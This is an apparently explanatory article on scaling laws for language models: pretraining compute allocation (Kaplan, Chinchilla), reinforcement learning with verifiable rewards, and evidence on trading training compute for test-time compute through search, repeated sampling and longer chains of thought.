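# Scaling Test-Time Compute and Reinforcement Learning: The Evidence Behind the Method Used to Build AI Models Since 2024

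## Background: pretraining scaling laws and two newer ways to spend compute

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one in stages, and pay for the computation in each stage as time on specialised chips. Until 2024 they put most of that computation into pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 model, developers have also spent heavily on reinforcement learning and test-time compute. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a program scores the model's attempts at problems. Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question after training.

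Researchers had already found formulas for pretraining that let a developer work out, before starting an expensive run, how large to make the model and roughly how well it would predict text. People interpreted the newer results with those formulas in mind.

### Tokens, parameters and FLOPs

Language models process text as tokens, which may be short words, fragments of longer words or punctuation marks. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted about 1.4 tokens per word in their training text. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Pretraining changes all of them slightly with each batch of text, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Researchers measure prediction error by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct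 token, averaged over the text. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 13.5%.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Passing one token through a model with N parameters takes about 2N of them, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. Training therefore costs about 6N FLOPs per token, and a run over D tokens costs

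C = 6ND

The shortcut leaves out only a little of the compute. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the compute in full for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and each total was within about 10% of the shortcut's estimate.

Because compute varies so widely between runs, researchers plot it on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor, such as from 10²⁰ FLOPs to 10²¹ to 10²². If loss is plotted on a logarithmic axis too, a straight line is a power law, meaning that every tenfold increase in compute divides the loss by the same number. If the other axis shows test accuracy on a linear scale, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. In both cases, each further step of improvement takes ten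 times as much compute as the one before.

### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two was limiting performance. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The exponent for compute was 0.050, so ten times the compute, allocated well, cut the loss by about 11%. Whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide hardly mattered. The compute exponent has held up. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) includes a survey of published values, and nearly all of them are near 0.05 when researchers fit a pure power law.

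Developers could use these scaling laws to decide how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. Since C = 6ND, the same budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They concluded that, for the lowest loss, model size should grow as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the budget should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text.

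Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer from more than 400 training runs, with models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In their clearest method, they set nine compute budgets, the largest of them 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and trained models of different sizes at each one. Larger models trained on less text, so that every run within a budget used the same compute. At each budget, the final loss formed a U-shaped curve when plotted against model size, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest had seen too little text. They fitted power laws to the lowest points of the nine curves and found that the best model size grew as C^0.49 and the best amount of data as C^0.51, which means that model size and data should grow in nearly equal proportion.

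They also wrote the loss as a single formula in both quantities:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, since nobody can predict language perfectly. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a fixed 6ND, the loss is lowest when α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty. If one side is larger, the developer should move compute towards it.

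Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement between the two studies to the learning-rate schedule, which makes each adjustment to the parameters smaller as a run goes on. The 2020 study used one schedule length for all its models, so a loss measured partway through a run looked worse than it would have in a run planned to stop there. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that much of the gap arose because the 2020 study left embedding parameters out of its counts. These parameters turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song simulated the later study with the 2020 study's counting method and small models, they got exponents close to the 2020 ones.

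### Gopher against Chinchilla

DeepMind had a model on which to test the new rule. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had seen 300 billion tokens. For the same compute, the fits of Hoffmann and colleagues called for a model of between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They built one at the top of that range, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting both models through the formulas above gives these values:

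| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Size penalty (A/N^α) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Data penalty (B/D^β) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Loss from the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Score on MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |

The two training budgets are closer than the shortcut suggests. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 5.46 × 10²³ FLOPs and 325 billion training tokens for Gopher, and 5.63 × 10²³ FLOPs for Chinchilla. Making the model four times smaller raised the size penalty by 0.03, and training it on more text lowered the data penalty by 0.09. The net reduction in loss was only 0.06, but Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and did better in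 51 of them. Chinchilla also took less compute to use, because generating each token of an answer takes about 2N FLOPs and its N was a quarter of Gopher's.

The comparison is imperfect. Chinchilla had a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that they had only two comparable runs at that scale. The printed coefficients also give a best size of about 32 billion parameters for Gopher's budget, while the paper reports 40 billion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the fit behind the formula had stopped too early and that rounding in the printed values biased its predictions. Their corrected fit changed the coefficients but agreed with the original paper's other two methods, so the advice still held. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla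 Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in various ways and also confirmed the advice.

Practitioners boiled all this down to a rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Pretraining produces a base model, which has been trained on a great deal of text, but only to predict likely continuations. A likely continuation of a mathematics problem may be a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning trains the model further, using a different objective.

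With verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's answers. The developer collects problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes several complete attempts at each problem, called rollouts. A rollout usually contains a chain of thought, which is the intermediate text the model writes before its answer. The program marks each rollout right or wrong. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token choices in successful rollouts more probable and those in failed rollouts less probable, and the cycle repeats with the adjusted model. Nobody has to write worked solutions or specify what good reasoning looks like. After enough of this training, a base model writes a long chain of thought before it answers and is called a reasoning model.

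In pretraining, the model learns from every token of existing text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model must first generate the text, at about 2N FLOPs per token, and a rollout of several thousand tokens may receive only a single score. If all the attempts at a problem fail, or all succeed, comparing them provides no training signal. RL compute therefore covers generating text as well as updating the model, and how much the model improves for a given amount of compute depends on whether the problems are of the right difficulty. The pretraining formula in N and D doesn't include the compute used for generation or the difficulty of the problems.

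### Three ways to spend compute on an answer

A developer, or a user, can also leave the parameters alone and spend more on each question.

Writing a longer chain of thought is the most direct way to use more compute at test time. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs for each token it writes, so a chain of 10,000 tokens takes twenty times as much compute as an answer of 500. The extra tokens let the model work through intermediate steps and revisit them.

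Another way is to draw many samples. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a probability p = 0.05 of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and an over 99% chance in a hundred. An average of 5% over a whole test may improve less with more attempts, because the model may never solve some of the problems. If it solves half the problems one time in ten and the other half never, its average is still 5%, but a hundred attempts raise it to 50% and further attempts can't raise it higher. Pass@k counts a problem as solved when any of the k answers is correct, which helps a user only if something can identify that answer. Without a checker, the user can take the most common answer.

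Search makes fuller use of a checker, a program or second model that scores partial solutions. The search drops the low-scoring ones and uses the remaining compute to continue the rest. If the scoring is faulty, the search will find answers that exploit the fault, so the result depends on the checker as much as on the model.

Using compute at test time also changes which model is best to pretrain. The 2022 formula finds the model with the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, and ignores the compute needed to use the model. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added a budget for repeated sampling, under which a smaller model gets more attempts. They fitted the combined formula to 106 models and found that the best choice was far smaller, and trained on far more text, than 20 tokens per parameter would suggest. They then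 trained models of that kind, which beat the conventional ones. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result for large ones is an extrapolation.

### Scaling curves and scaling laws

A scaling curve is a plot of measured performance against compute. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a plot and used to predict performance at amounts of compute that nobody has tried, so later measurements can show it to be wrong. The two plots in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, are scaling curves with no formula given.

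OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a good example of a scaling law used for prediction. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results from it, the company accurately predicted the model's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code. It also predicted GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems, using models trained with up to a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. Even in a project organised around prediction, the forecasts were somewhat less reliable for a test that people care about than for loss.

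A scaling law can be unreliable even when the data behind it form a smooth curve. The 2020 and 2022 studies both had smooth data, but a developer with ten times the budget would have built quite different models depending on which study it followed. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, traces such disagreements to choices about the form of the equation, the training set-up and the fitting procedure, and finds that papers often leave out the details needed to check them.

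Each law also holds only over a limited range. Kaplan and colleagues calculated where their own equations had to break down, because at large enough scales the compute law gives a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that the two laws cross near 10,000 petaflop/s-days (about 9 × 10²³ FLOPs), give or take a factor of ten, and thought that point was many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained for a paper published four months later, used about a third of that compute. Kaplan and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no theory of why the laws held, and that without one it was hard to say when to trust them.

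### From measurement to building plan

The history of the pretraining laws has a shape that one can look for elsewhere. It has four parts:

1. Researchers measure a regularity in small experiments.
2. They publish it in usable detail.
3. Builders use it to allocate compute.
4. Others adopt it, and spending follows.

The experiments were small by later standards. The largest model in the 2020 study had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, and the largest compute budget in the 2022 valley experiments was about 1/190 of Gopher's. The papers reported their exponents, coefficients and methods in enough detail that Besiroglu and colleagues later found the mistakes.

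Developers used the results almost at once, starting in the organisations where the researchers worked. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, cites the scaling analysis as the reason for training much larger models on many fewer tokens than was usual. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its loss stayed close to the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, which gave developers more reason to trust the law. DeepMind likewise applied its own scaling result when it trained Chinchilla.

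Other organisations adopted the scaling rules too, including the early mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues list the largest models of the period after GPT-3 as Jurassic-1 with 178 billion parameters, Gopher with 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion, all trained on about 300 billion tokens. By their 2022 analysis, several organisations had spent large sums on models that were too big for their data. Others then adopted the corrected rule. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes how the financial-data company put its compute budget into the published equations, which gave a size of 50 to 53 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion training tokens. The company built a model with 50 billion parameters, although it had only about 700 billion tokens. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), from a chip maker, found that 20 tokens per parameter was close to the best ratio on a different collection of text. According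 to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta fitted its own law to runs of up to 10²² FLOPs and extrapolated it 3,800-fold, to a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵. The law gave an optimal size of 402 billion parameters, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion.

Not every company kept publishing details of its models. The scaling formulas were already in general use when OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute in 2023, citing competition and safety. OpenAI plotted its predictions with compute shown only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

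Compute budgets grew throughout this period. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs to train in 2020, and PaLM, a 2022 Google model, took about eight times as many, according to figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Llama 3 took about 120 times as many as GPT-3. Chips improved, so training costs grew more slowly than FLOP counts. It is harder to establish how much of the growth the scaling laws caused, since companies with more money would have trained bigger models anyway. But Hoffmann and colleagues, who were building such models at the time, wrote that the field had been training larger and larger models as a result of the 2020 finding.

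## Open experiments on spending more compute per question

Before OpenAI released o1, other researchers had published measurements of how much extra test-time compute improves performance. One of the earliest studies used a board game and took about 600 hours of GPU time.

### Training against search in Hex

Hex is a two-player game in which players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board until one of them connects their own two sides. It suits scaling experiments because a bigger board makes the game harder. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the network suggests promising continuations and a tree search explores them, running the network once for every position it visits. The search usually finds a better move than the network would alone,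 and training adjusts the network towards the search's choices. After training, the experimenter can change only the test-time compute by making the search larger or smaller.

Jones trained about 200 networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The snapshots played about 700 million matches against one another. Jones converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where the gap between two ratings gives the stronger player's chance of winning, and set perfect play at zero. Over the range where play was still improving, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points, and a network with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three.

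All of those matches used a search of 64 positions per move. Jones credits Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 pretraining study, with suggesting that the search be varied too. Some of the 9 × 9 networks played again with searches of between 1 and 512 positions, and their ratings rose along an S-shaped curve as the search grew. Jones could then work out which combinations of training and search produced a given rating. A network with ten times the training compute needed about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute to reach the same rating, down to the minimum search of one position. Ten times the test-time compute could replace about seven times the training compute.

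Jones had thought of test-time compute as much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, Jones attributed the result to the fact that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all of them. The two kinds of compute trade at nearly equal multiples, but the amounts being multiplied differ enormously. GPT-3, for example, took about 900 billion times as much compute to train as it uses for each token it writes. If the Hex rate applied to GPT-3, multiplying its compute per token by fifteen would use less compute overall than multiplying its training compute by ten, as long as it wrote fewer than roughly 600 billion tokens in total.

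*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) used a formula made of smoothly joined power laws to accurately predict the performance of one of Jones's networks at search sizes outside the fitted range. This result covers only one network playing one game, Hex, which has a ceiling at perfect play that most uses of language models lack.

### Exchange rates for other methods

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, looked for similar trades elsewhere. They collected published data on several techniques and repeated the Hex experiment. The table shows the widest trade they found for each technique with performance held constant, converted from powers of ten to multiples.

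| Technique | Source of the data | Training compute | Test-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more text | Chinchilla formula | 16× | 5× |
| Larger or smaller tree search | Hex | 40× | 40× |
| Pruning (removing the smallest parameters) | Image models | 10× | 10× |
| Repeated sampling, ten answers submitted | Programming problems | 10× | 28× |
| Repeated sampling, every answer checked | Programming problems | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

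The programming data came from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests. When limited to ten submissions per problem, it could match a version trained with ten times as much compute by using about 28 times as much compute to generate and filter candidate answers.

Jones's figure of fifteen applies to the middle of the range, because in Hex the amount of search needed to replace training depended on how good the players already were. Weak players needed about forty times the search to make up for a tenfold cut in training, while strong players could make up for a fortyfold cut with thirteen times the search. At perfect play no trade was possible, because only one combination of network and search reached that level.

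The million-fold entry at the bottom is by far the least certain. To get it, Villalobos and Atkinson extended a fitted curve over twice the range of their data, and results from Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, levelled off where the curve would have kept rising. They said they had low confidence in the estimate. For most language tasks, they expected ten to a hundred times more test-time compute to reduce the training compute needed by about a factor of ten.

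The researchers had no figure for chain of thought and could find little data on how it scaled. At that time, developers could choose whether to use the technique but not how much. OpenAI's plot of o1's accuracy against test-time compute appeared fourteen months later. Even without that curve, the researchers expected that companies would sell versions of their models that were cheap to run and could keep more capable, more expensive ones for internal use.

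Toby Ord, a philosopher, drew on both studies in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* to estimate that ten times the test-time compute is often worth between three and ten times the pretraining compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a newer estimate in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, using GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, while the others needed 111,300. MIRI puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but its token counts give about 14 times, which is very near Jones's figure. The agreement is partly luck, because released models differ in much besides compute. Models with less training compute are also usually smaller and use less compute per token, so the ratio would be lower if measured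 in FLOPs.

### The arithmetic of repeated sampling

Drawing many answers is the easiest of these methods to analyse, because the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives the chance of solving a problem within k independent attempts when each attempt succeeds with probability p. Coverage on a benchmark is the average of this chance over all the problems, and it changes with k quite differently from the curve for any single problem.

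Suppose that half the problems in a set have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.001:

| Samples (k) | Solved where p = 0.1 | Solved where p = 0.001 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |

Each tenfold increase in samples adds 22 to 28 percentage points of coverage, so the last column is close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Neither half of the set follows such a line on its own. A hundred samples solve nearly all the easier problems but very few of the harder ones. Putting the average p of about 0.05 into the formula would wrongly predict 99% coverage at a hundred samples.

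### Ten thousand attempts at a problem

In July 2024, two months before the o1 announcement, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on this scale in *Large Language Monkeys*. They used two sets of mathematics word problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), a set of formal proofs, a set of contest programming problems (CodeContests), and a set of real faults in open-source software (SWE-bench Lite). They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem on every set except SWE-bench Lite.

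The software result attracted the most attention. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, fixed 15.9% of the faults in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per fault, at least one succeeded on 56% of them. The best system at the time, built on stronger models, fixed 43% with a single attempt. Repeated attempts could also cost less than one attempt with another model. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per fault fixed 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

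Brown and colleagues fitted the coverage c with the formula

c ≈ exp(ak^b)

where a and b are both negative when coverage rises. At one sample c equals e^a. As k grows, k^b shrinks towards zero and c approaches 1. A curve of this form drawn through the two SWE-bench figures has b of about −0.21 and would reach 70% at 2,500 attempts, which nobody ran. The formula fitted most of the measured curves well, though some departed from it, most clearly on the formal proofs. It also has no asymptote below 100%, so it assumes that every problem is solvable with enough attempts. The Pythia models, a family of small open models, solved none of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts.

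Within a family of models, the coverage curves had much the same shape when the number of samples was plotted on a logarithmic axis, and they differed mainly in how far left or right they sat. A weaker model could therefore roughly match a stronger one in the same family by drawing a fixed multiple of the samples, a trade-off similar to the one Jones found in Hex. Which model gave the most coverage for a fixed number of FLOPs depended on the task. On that measure, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, beat the 70-billion version on both sets of word problems and on the proofs, while the larger model almost always did better on CodeContests.

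A puzzle remained in the smoothness of the curves. For a single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially, which is far faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how the average over a benchmark can still follow one. When coverage is high, −log c is close to the share of problems still unsolved, and that share is the average of (1 − p)^k over the benchmark. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). If the density of problems near p = 0 has the form Cp^(b−1), where this b is positive, the unsolved share for large k is

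∫ Cp^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = CΓ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant once b is fixed. The result is a power law in k. If problems are spread evenly over the small values of p, b is 1 and ten times the samples leave a tenth as many unsolved. If they crowd towards zero so that b is 0.3, ten times the samples only halve the number.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in coverage implies this kind of crowding. They then checked the account against the earlier data for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. Each problem's curve was exponential, the average followed a power law, and the values of p were distributed as the theory requires. Their result makes it possible to forecast coverage with less compute, by estimating the distribution of p from a modest number of samples and calculating coverage for larger numbers. On artificial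 data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the coverage curve.

It also changes what the exponent means. In the pretraining laws, loss is an average over an enormous body of text, but the exponent for coverage depends on how many nearly impossible problems a benchmark happens to include. Removing those problems would change the exponent even if the model stayed the same.

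### Recognising the right answer

Coverage is useful only if someone can pick out the correct answer. With a proof or a program, a computer can test every sample. The word problems have no such test when the answer is unknown, so Brown and colleagues tried three common ways to choose an answer: taking the most frequent one, taking the one rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and taking a vote weighted by those ratings. On MATH, the smaller Llama 3 model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the share of problems answered correctly with the best of the three methods rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

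Voting stalls because it works by removing the noise in a model's answers, and little noise is left after about a hundred samples. If a model gives the right answer once in a thousand attempts and the same wrong answer three hundred times, more attempts only make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

Guessing can inflate coverage figures. Pythia-160M, which has a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, went from 0.27% on MATH with one sample to 57% with 10,000. Some of this increase must be guesswork, because many MATH answers are small numbers and the check covers only the final answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had led to correct answers and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, but these came from a model fifty times larger working on the easier GSM8K problems. Guessing is less likely to explain correct answers on CodeContests, where a program has to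 pass several tests, and the Pythia models scored zero there.

Automatic checkers make mistakes too. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave different results on the same code, though leaving those problems out made little difference to the findings. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions rejected at least one solution listed as correct. The 56% score on SWE-bench Lite also treats a fault as fixed if any of 250 attempts passes the benchmark's scoring tests. A programmer with a new fault seldom has tests for the repair, so comparing that score with the 43% of a system that submitted one answer overstates the advantage of repeated sampling.

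### Spending by difficulty

Repeated sampling treats every question alike. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (August 2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind asked whether it would be better to treat easy and hard questions differently. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 test questions from MATH. They drew 2,048 answers to each question and sorted the questions into five equal groups by how often the model was right.

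The researchers spent some of the extra compute on search guided by a process reward model, which estimates after each step of a solution how likely it is to end correctly. They trained this model without human labels by having the language model finish solutions many times from each step and counting how many were correct. Beam search keeps the best-scoring steps and samples several continuations of each. They compared it with best-of-N, in which the language model writes N complete solutions and the reward model picks among them.

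Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with few samples but often did worse with many. On the two easiest groups of questions, more search lowered accuracy as the search began to find solutions that scored higher than they deserved. Some of these ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. On the third and fourth groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest fifth of the questions, no method made much progress. The most thorough method, which looked several steps ahead before scoring, generally did worst for the compute it used.

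They also trained the model to revise its own answers, using examples in which up to four wrong answers preceded a right one. Accuracy rose with successive revisions, but the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the procedure had to choose the best answer from the whole chain. Accuracy on easy questions was highest when all the compute went to revisions. Harder questions needed a mix of revisions and fresh starts, presumably because a first attempt that takes the wrong approach is hard to fix.

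By choosing the best method for each difficulty group, Snell and colleagues matched best-of-N with up to four times less compute. With revisions, their approach did better with 64 samples than best-of-N did with 256, and with search, 16 samples came close to best-of-N with 64. These savings leave out the compute needed to estimate a question's difficulty, as Snell and colleagues acknowledged. The estimate took 2,048 samples per question, eight times the largest budget in the experiment, even when a reward model judged difficulty without the correct answers. A developer could achieve the fourfold saving only with an accurate estimate of difficulty that required no extra compute.

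The paper's other main result concerns the choice between more test-time compute and a larger model. Suppose a developer plans to pretrain on X tokens and then generate Y tokens of answers. A model M times larger multiplies both costs by M. With the usual shortcuts of 6N FLOPs per training token and 2N per generated token, a developer who keeps the smaller model and puts the whole difference into answers can generate

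M + 3(M − 1)X/Y

times as many tokens per question. Snell and colleagues compared their model with one about 14 times larger. At M = 14, the smaller model gets about 400 times as many tokens if Y is a tenth of X, 53 times if they are equal, and only 18 times if Y is ten times X. The results followed this pattern. When the planned use was light, extra test-time compute often beat the larger model. As use grew, it remained the better choice on easy questions, and the larger model was better on hard ones.

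The larger model answered each question once, with no search or revision. The experiment supports choosing a smaller model and using it intensively under certain conditions, but it did not test a large model used the same way. For the hardest questions, the paper recommended more pretraining because the smaller model rarely produced anything worth selecting or revising.

### Longer chains of thought

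Most of the models in these experiments wrote fairly short solutions. Once reasoning models became available, researchers could vary the length of the chain of thought itself. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues extended it by making a model continue past the point where it would have stopped. They presented this as a simple way to improve performance with more test-time compute.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning could strengthen a mistaken approach and lower accuracy on artificial tasks. They built the tasks to isolate particular abilities, such as counting despite irrelevant details or predicting a quantity from data with a misleading correlation. These tasks can show that longer reasoning sometimes does harm, but they give little idea of how often it does so on ordinary questions.

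A larger comparison followed in December 2025. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, ran eight open models, six of them reasoning models, on GPQA Diamond and on three sets of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. The models wrote more than 30 billion tokens. For each model the authors compared its shorter and longer chains, using only problems on which it had produced both. These are the percentages correct for five of the reasoning models:

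| Model | Easy problems, short chains | Easy problems, long chains | Hard problems, short chains | Hard problems, long chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 95 | 72 | 61 | 48 |
| QwQ-32B | 91 | 70 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92 | 85 | 48 | 53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 | 63 | 22 | 45 |
| R1-32B | 92 | 62 | 33 | 34 |

On easy problems, short chains were always better. On hard ones, Qwen3-32B was right twice as often in its long chains as in its short ones, while R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, did worse in its long chains. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the reinforcement-learning algorithms used to train the models, some of which are known to be biased with respect to length. That is plausible, but they did not train any models to test it. Their grouping of models is also fragile in places. R1-32B, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, is counted as benefiting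 from long chains on hard problems because of a difference of one percentage point.

The figures also don't show that cutting R1's chains short would raise its score. A chain may be long because the model is stuck, which would make its length a symptom of failure. Experiments that artificially extend a chain change its length directly, so their results can differ from these figures without either being wrong.

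The same study compared voting among all of several chains, voting among only the shortest or longest, and beam search. No single method was best for every model and compute budget. When compute is plentiful, the study recommends a simple majority vote for every model, and the choice of method matters mainly when compute is scarce. On AIME 2024, taking the shortest of eight chains scored 80% for QwQ-32B, against 83% for the vote, but only 40% for Qwen3-32B, against 90%. The study reports a roughly tenfold reduction in tokens for QwQ-32B, but this seems to leave out the text that the seven abandoned attempts had already produced. Each of the two 2025 AIME sets has only 15 questions, so a single answer moves a score by nearly seven points.

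Two of the 2025 study's findings appear to contradict Snell and colleagues. Wider beam search never helped and often did harm, and the best method did not depend on the difficulty of the question. The two sets of results can both hold because the experiments differed. The 2024 beam search used a trained model to score each step, while the 2025 version kept the continuations to which the language model itself assigned the highest probability. The 2025 study also left out trained revision, which had produced much of the earlier benefit from sorting questions by difficulty. Reasoning models also already adapt to difficulty to some extent, since every model in the 2025 study wrote more on harder problems without being instructed to.

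### Choosing a model to sample from

Developers who expect a model to be used heavily have a reason to train it on more than the 20 tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla rule recommends. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) describes a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process two trillion tokens over its lifetime. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead saves 17% of the total compute. Developers were already moving in this direction. Meta trained the smallest Llama 2 model on about 290 tokens per parameter, and Google trained its 7-billion-parameter Gemma on about 860.

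That calculation assumes one pass per question. Roberts and colleagues, whose 2026 study of small models favoured much more text per parameter, added the number of samples k to the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The new term penalises making too few attempts. Since 2Nk cannot exceed the inference budget C, k is at most C/2N, and at that limit the term becomes G(2N/C)^γ, which grows with the size of the model. The formula therefore penalises size directly, whereas the original penalised it only because a larger model left less compute for data. With a budget equal to one pass through the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, a 7-billion-parameter model gets ten attempts and a 1-billion-parameter model gets seventy.

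They also fitted a version that predicts coverage directly and allows for problems of varying difficulty, which avoids the error of putting an average p into the formula. Both versions gave the same broad advice. When fitted to conventional models and used to predict the results of heavily trained ones, the loss version had an average error of 2.8% and the coverage version had one of 8.4%. Both were somewhat too optimistic.

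In the direct comparison, every model had the same training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and the same inference budget. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best conventional model had 455 million parameters and reached 27.3% coverage with the two or so attempts the inference budget allowed. A model with 37 million parameters, trained on roughly 3,100 tokens per parameter, reached 49.9% with 27 attempts. The heavily trained models won on all eight tasks, although the scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, were only 0.14% and 0.07%. The advantage remained after fine-tuning, but the best model size moved somewhat back towards the conventional one.

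The forecasts run to 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 390,000 times the largest training budget in the experiment and a far longer extrapolation than Meta's for Llama 3. A more basic limitation is that the formula optimizes for coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right, and so assumes there is a way to pick out the right answer. On tasks without a checker, voting levels off after about a hundred samples, so most of the extra attempts made possible by using a tiny model would be wasted. The formula also has no term for the length of a chain of thought, even though reasoning models spend most of their test-time compute on long chains of thought.

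### From open models to frontier systems

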